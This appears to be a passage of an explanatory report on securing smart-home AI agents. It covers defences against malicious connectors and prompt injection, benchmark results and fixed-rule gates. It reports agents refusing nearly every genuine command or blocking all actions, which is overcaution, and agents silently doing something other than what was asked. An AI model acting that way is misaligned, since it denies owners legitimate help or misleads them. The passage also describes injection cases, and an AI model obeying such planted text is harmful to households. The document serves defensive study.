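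| Separate sensitive tools from public ones | Keep one agent for the house, without email, calendar or unknown connectors | Classifying all data and tools |
| Filter outgoing traffic | Block internet access on the router for devices that work without it | Running a proxy with a list of permitted addresses |
| Check the values in each call | Set a minimum temperature on the thermostat itself | Writing checks into the connector |
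| Isolate tools and limit their rights | Give the agent its own account with few rights | Setting operating-system rules for each tool |
| Sign messages | Nothing | Changing the client and the server |
| Filter the output of tools | Nothing, beyond choosing an agent whose developer does this | Inspecting output between tools |
| Log every call | Look through the device history now and then | Central monitoring with alerts |
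| Track and repair vulnerabilities | Keep a list of connectors and tokens, and delete those no longer in use | Following security notices |
| Scan the network for open servers | Little, without help | Running scanning tools regularly |

Separating tools is the most valuable of these measures for a household, because it costs no money and works even if the model follows a malicious instruction. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attack depended on one agent having both connectors. An agent that has only the home connector reads no recipes, invitations or facts of the day. The owner loses some convenience, since this agent can't warm the house when the calendar shows a flight home. Separation also doesn't help if the home connector itself is malicious.

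People who followed the manufacturer's own link to a connector would have avoided postmark-mcp. This precaution helps less with the many devices whose only connector comes from a hobbyist. According to its directory entry, *Postmark*, the official Postmark server now labels its tools as read-only or destructive, but an impostor could copy the labels along with the code.

The advice on updates is the hardest to follow. The NSA advises organisations to install fixes for known vulnerabilities, while Invariant Labs advises users to stay on the version they approved. Both are reasonable, because an update can fix a vulnerability or introduce one. A company can have somebody read the changes first, but a household can't, so it has to either update automatically or go without the fixes.

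Waiting a week or two before installing an ordinary update may be a reasonable compromise. The malicious version of postmark-mcp appeared on 17 September and was gone from npm by the 25th, so an owner who waited ten days would never have received it. But the same delay would leave a known vulnerability in the lock's connector unpatched for ten days, and waiting helps only if other people install the update first and one of them checks what it does.

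## How smart-home agents and their safeguards perform in tests

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in a simulated home where a user asked an agent to warm the kitchen with the heat pump, but the kitchen didn't have one. The agent, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, operated the living room heat pump instead. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the call was valid, so there was no reason for ordinary software to block it.

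Most tests of home agents run in simulators like this one, where a wrong command harms nobody. These tests show how often models give wrong commands. A few newer studies also test the safeguards.

### Devices that don't exist

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions for them. Many instructions are invalid because they name a device that the room doesn't have or a function that the device lacks. The model should answer these with a fixed error code.

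A sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), which uses the same test, lists the devices with their current settings and permitted values, so the model doesn't have to guess what exists. The prompt also includes an instruction to use only the methods provided.

An answer counts as a success only if every command in it is right. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

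| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid command | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One invalid command | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several valid commands | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several commands, all invalid | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Valid and invalid commands mixed | 2% | 23% | 38% |

The score of zero overstates the failure. The test set had only 97 such instructions, and GPT-4o scored 55% on a measure that gives partial credit, so it probably rejected many of the individual commands. Giving it four examples raised its success rate to 62%, which suggests it had partly misunderstood what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Examples helped DeepSeek-V3 much less, and it reached only 11%.

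These models are old now, but Seo and colleagues tested 18 models, including the newer GPT-5.1, on 600 tasks, half of them impossible. Some of the impossible tasks involve a device that is missing from a room, such as the kitchen. Others require more than a device can do, such as extra cooling from an air conditioner already at full power, and still others contain contradictory times.

GPT-5.1 carried out 86% of the possible direct commands and correctly explained the problem in 92% of the impossible ones. It did worse when the user only hinted at a wish, for example by complaining that the room felt sticky. It handled 80% of these requests when they were possible and 50% when they weren't. Each percentage comes from 50 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 50% is large.

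GPT-4.1 often identified a vague request as impossible but then did something else. This is a more awkward failure than overlooking the problem, because the owner gets neither the requested action nor an explanation.

### Automations that fail later

Scheduling tasks were the hardest in *SimuHome*. Among the tasks that could be completed, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 60% of those that set a time for an action and 56% of those that required two appliances to finish at the same time.

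The difference is partly due to the feedback the agent receives. When a direct command contains a mistake, the simulator returns an error and the agent can try again. More than 40% of the successful direct-command tasks included such a correction. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has stored the plan, so the agent receives no error if a command in the plan later fails.

Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules before and after they ran. It repaired at most 18.5% of its failures on one type of task and none on another. When the simulator immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, the model repaired between 55% and 67%. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, since a real home would first need a reliable way to detect the failure. They also suggest letting an agent test its plan in a simulator that runs faster than real time.

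By June 2026 the best scores were higher, but agents still often failed at automations. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks. An agent had to change the right devices and no others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 85.2%. It scored 94% on simple commands but only 64% on automations, or 71% when given a summary of the whole home at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close behind overall and scored 69% on automations.

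Models also did worse in larger homes. *SMH-Bench* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 95.3% in small homes to 83.8% in a home with 135 devices. Both figures are higher than the model's overall score of 83.5% under the same conditions, which is hard to reconcile, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

Some failures in these tests would not cause a wrong physical action. The most common error of DeepSeek-V3.2, the model whose mistakes the researchers examined, was output in the wrong format, which a real connector would usually reject. The rate of wrong physical actions must therefore be lower than the failure rate. For automations, however, a command that never runs can be just as bad, for example if it was meant to protect the pipes from frost.

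### Mixed requests and broken homes

For *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested six models in October using the *HomeBench* test suite. They sampled 250 requests from the benchmark's hardest category, in which each request mixes valid and invalid commands.

Each model's F1 score combines the share of its commands that were correct with the share of the correct commands that it gave. Scores ranged from 27.7% for Gemma 2, a small Google model, to 89.9% for xAI's Grok with an automatically improved prompt. Letting a model work in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing lowered the scores of five of the six models, in most cases by less than the margin of error.

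The 89.9% score gives credit for partly correct answers, so a model can score that high and still make mistakes in many requests. In the original benchmark, o3-mini had an F1 score of 86% on this category but got everything right in only 38% of requests. These requests involve about six devices on average. If a model gets each of six commands right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right 53% of the time.

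Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tested whether agents can fix problems in a home. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 cases, checked them by hand and used 25. The cases include power cuts, lost connections, sensors that disagree and threats to life. All six models scored poorly, between 33% and 49%. The researchers conclude that agents working in a loop generally did as well as or better than agents giving a single answer, but most of the differences fall within the margins of error, which reach ten points with 25 cases.

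The result is disappointing for owners who give an agent wide access so it can get the boiler working again. But the test was very small, and the researchers chose models partly for their low price. A stronger model might do much better.

In a separate trial, the researchers connected an agent to a live Home Assistant installation through the general programming interface, because Assist excludes administrative work. The agent had a temporary token that the owner could revoke, and it had no tools for changing the operating system or network settings. It switched lights and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked it for restricted information, it tried to obtain it with the tools it had, but failed.

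The installation contained real devices, such as a smart light, and dummy ones. The researchers left out critical devices as a sensible precaution, so the study did not test how the agent would handle a real lock or boiler. They also report no success rate for the trial.

### What a home agent sees and hears

An agent with a camera and a microphone picks up a lot that isn't meant for it, such as a film character asking someone to open the door or a guest mentioning the assistant by name. In *PromptShield Home* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues use the term ambient multimodal prompt injection for cases where a model mistakes such sights and sounds for its user's command. Unlike the calendar attack on Gemini, these cases may involve no attacker.

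The researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television, and scored 17 video clips.

| Scene | Clips | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Speech addressed to somebody else, or to nobody | 7 | Do nothing |
| Television speech or text on a screen that resembles a command | 3 | Do nothing |
| A pose, gesture or heart reading that resembles an emergency | 4 | Act on the one real fall |
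| Occupants in conflict | 1 | Ask, or do nothing |
| A genuine command | 2 | Carry it out |

Researchers compared simple detectors, such as one that listens for a wake word, with language models that process video. Some of the models also received sound or a transcript, and some worked in groups.

| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Right actions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
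| Video model | 0 | 0 |
| Video model with a description of the scene | 1 | 0 |
| Video model with a transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Model with video and sound | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Three specialised agents | 0 | 0 |
| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues noted what the detectors would do in each scene, such as mistake a yoga pose for a fall, without running them. The 14 wrong actions are therefore an assumption.

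The models, by contrast, ignored the television but also refused nearly every genuine command, and every configuration missed the real fall. The three specialised agents voted to block the action in all 17 clips, which gives them an accuracy of 82%, the same as an assistant that never acts.

Adding a transcript made the video model less safe, because the speech recognition was noisy. Showing it more frames didn't help it recognise the fall, and with 64 or more frames it acted on a scene it had previously handled correctly. The model with video and sound asked the user what to do in 82% to 100% of the clips. When the researchers repeated the test five times, the model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips, so its frequent questions may not reflect caution.

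Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each decision to whichever system handles it best. They calculate that a perfect selector, which they say they have not built, would be right in 94.1% of cases when choosing between the detectors and the video model. That figure is a poor measure of either system, because a perfect selector would score 100% by choosing between "always act" and "never act".

Their more specific proposal is to use a sensitive motion sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. That could work with a better model, but the models they tested would have filtered out the real fall too.

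The test used 17 clips, so one different decision changes the results a lot. The models were fairly small, though the larger video model still needed about 60 GB of graphics memory, more than almost any household has. Only three clips contained anything like an injected command, and the researchers did not keep changing the wording until it worked, as a determined attacker would.

### A language model as the resident

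*Fuzzing* means testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. In *From Ideal to Real* (November 2026), Li, Ban and colleagues use it to look for unsafe behaviour in a smart home, with a language model imitating the resident. They argue that earlier tests assumed ideal decisions, whereas real people do things like leave a window open.

The simulated home is one room with a heater, an air conditioner, a humidifier, a vent, a window, a television and a coffee machine. Outdoor conditions come from weather records for 2018 to 2023. Every 30 minutes of simulated time, the model receives the time, temperature, humidity and state of the devices, and decides which devices to switch. Every minute, a program checks whether ten safety rules are being followed. For example, the heater and the air conditioner must never run together, and the window must be closed when everyone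 is out.

Without the simulated resident, four of the ten rules were broken in the room, mostly in cold weather. With a resident, violations of all ten became more frequent, and the rules on temperature, humidity and the open window were affected most. An arrangement of devices can therefore look safe for years in a simulation simply because it includes no resident who uses them.

It is unclear whether the models behave like residents, because Li and colleagues did not compare their choices with those of real people. The models were Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023. One of the sample answers given to them as guidance puts the room at 0°C in one line and at 16°C in another. Li and colleagues removed answers in which they couldn't find the expected keywords, but a bad decision in the right format would pass this check.

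Some of the violations may therefore come from a weak model misreading a thermometer. Even if so, the study still shows what can happen when such a model controls the heating and the window.

### Training, confirmation and fixed rules

Developers can try to prevent a wrong action by making the model less likely to request it, having a person approve the request, or letting ordinary software decide which requests may reach the device.

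**Training and filtering** can reduce some failures but don't eliminate them. Seo and colleagues trained two models on 204 successful conversations from GPT-5.1. Training raised the share of impossible direct commands that the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, recognised from 8% to 30%, but its success with possible ones fell slightly, from 28% to 24%. Neither model improved at coordinating two appliances. Filters on incoming text can also fail. SafeBreach got past Google's improved defences for Gemini.

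**Confirmation** depends on the user knowing what they want. The owner who asked for a warmer kitchen would probably notice that a request to start the heat pump in the living room didn't match. But if a model requested confirmation as often as the one in *PromptShield Home*, which did so for nearly every clip, its owner would soon press yes out of habit. None of these studies measured how carefully people read such requests.

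**Fixed rules** don't depend on what the model has understood. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built a system of this kind for a gateway, the device through which a group of connected devices reaches the network. It chooses defences against network attacks and does not operate household devices, but the same design would work for a lamp or a lock. The process has four steps:

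1. The gateway summarises the current threat and its own spare capacity.
2. Several language-model agents propose a combination of defences.
3. A conventional program rejects anything outside a catalogue of ten defences, anything that conflicts, and anything the gateway lacks the capacity to run.
4. If a proposal passes, the gateway activates it. If not, it falls back on a basic policy of limiting and filtering traffic.

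An attacker who manipulates the network traffic may influence what the models propose but can't add to the catalogue's ten defences. This guarantee holds only if the catalogue and the checking program are intact, which Jamshidi and colleagues assume.

The gate approved only 4 of 500 proposals in one run and 5 of 1,000 in another. The basic policy therefore made nearly all the decisions, and it is unclear what the language models added. The violations the researchers list, such as defences in the wrong order or too little capacity, affected less than 5% of decisions, so most proposals seem to have failed for other reasons. A typical decision took more than 22 seconds, which is far too long for switching on a light.

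Fixed rules can also be wrong. One rule in the fuzzing study by Li and colleagues is described as turning the heater off when the room is warm and nobody is home, but the formula the computer checks uses "or" instead of "and". That formula would require the heater to be off whenever the house is empty, even if the pipes were freezing.

| | Training or filtering | Confirmation | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
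| What it checks | How the text or request looks | Whether the owner wants this | Whether the command is on the list and within limits |
| Typical failure | An unfamiliar wording gets through | The owner approves without reading | The rule permits too much or contains an error |
| Effect of repeated attempts | One eventually succeeds | The owner gets tired of refusing | None, if the rule forbids the command |
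| Cost to the owner | Some valid requests fail | Interruptions | Some useful commands are never available |

### A filter that misses 2%

The figures here are illustrative and don't describe any product. Suppose a filter catches 98% of malicious messages. One attempt then has a 2% chance of getting through. For an attacker to fail 50 times in a row, the filter has to work 50 times in a row, and the probability of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is the rest:

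1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

| Attempts | Filter misses 2% | Filter misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Making the filter twenty times better helps a good deal, but someone who can send messages automatically can also try twenty times as often.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true in practice. A filter that has blocked a message will usually block an identical copy, so the attacker has to vary the wording. Repeated attempts from one sender may also look suspicious. But an attacker who can see which messages fail learns from them and may need fewer than 50 attempts.

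An attacker could cause the same problem for many households without singling anyone out. If the attacker sends one message to each of 50 homes, the filter will let through one on average, which may be enough for the attacker's purposes.

### One rule set, four commands

An owner could combine these safeguards by deciding in advance how much damage an agent could do with each command, such as dimming a lamp, raising the boiler's water temperature, opening the garage door or disabling the smoke alarm.

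| Command | Can the owner reverse it? | Possible injury | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim a lamp | Yes, at the switch | A fall on dark stairs | Carry it out |
| Raise the boiler's setting | Yes, but the water cools slowly, and a burn remains | Scalding | Carry it out up to 55°C, refuse above that |
| Open the garage door | The door yes, a burglary no | An intruder in the house | Ask the owner |
| Disable the smoke alarm | The setting yes, a fire no | Death | Refuse |

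The consequences of changing a device's setting matter as well as the setting itself, as with the boiler and the window in the calendar attack. Judged by the setting alone, the smoke alarm would look as harmless as the lamp.

The program that enforces the rules can be very simple:

```python
def decide(command, value=None):
    if command == "dim lamp":
        return "run"
    if command == "set water temperature":
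        return "run" if 45 <= value <= 55 else "refuse"
    if command == "open garage door":
        return "ask owner"
    return "refuse"
```

The last line covers the smoke alarm and every command the owner hasn't thought of. The temperatures are examples, and an installer should choose the real ones, because dangerous bacteria can grow in water kept too cool in a tank.

Suppose 50 malicious messages reach this house and its filter again has a 2% chance of missing each one. If they target the lamp, there is a 64% chance that it dims at least once. If they target the boiler, the water can reach 55°C but no more. The garage door stays closed unless the owner also approves the request. If the owner carelessly approves one such request in ten, the chance that the door opens falls from 64% to about 10%. The smoke alarm stays on however many messages arrive, as long as the agent has no other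 way to reach it. Google's ban on unlocking doors depends on the same condition.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to catch with such rules. If the house had two boilers, a command sent to the wrong one would pass if the temperature was within limits. The rules also have to cover the actions in stored automations. A rule that only blocks actions does not help the fallen person described in *PromptShield Home*. The fall sensor should be able to call for help without going through a model first.

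### Advice for industrial plants

Engineers in power stations and waterworks have had to think about such questions for much longer. They call the equipment that controls physical processes *operational technology*. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on using AI with this equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

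The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and a model can invent plausible but false information that misleads the people in charge.

According to CISA, operators typically use more specialised predictive AI models close to the machinery, for instance to spot equipment that is about to fail. Language models usually work in the business network, possibly with data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend sending plant data out to the AI system so that the system needs no permanent access to the plant's network.

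Where AI does take part in control, they advise operators to limit what it can do without a human in the loop and to make sure the process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to more errors, and that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment without it.

The guidance is advice for critical infrastructure and does not bind households, which have no control room or staff on shift. Some of it still works at home. A boiler can keep its own thermostat and overheating cut-out, independent of the agent. An owner could also give the agent a daily file of the boiler's readings instead of an access token. The agent could then work out when the boiler stopped reporting, but a person would have to restart it.
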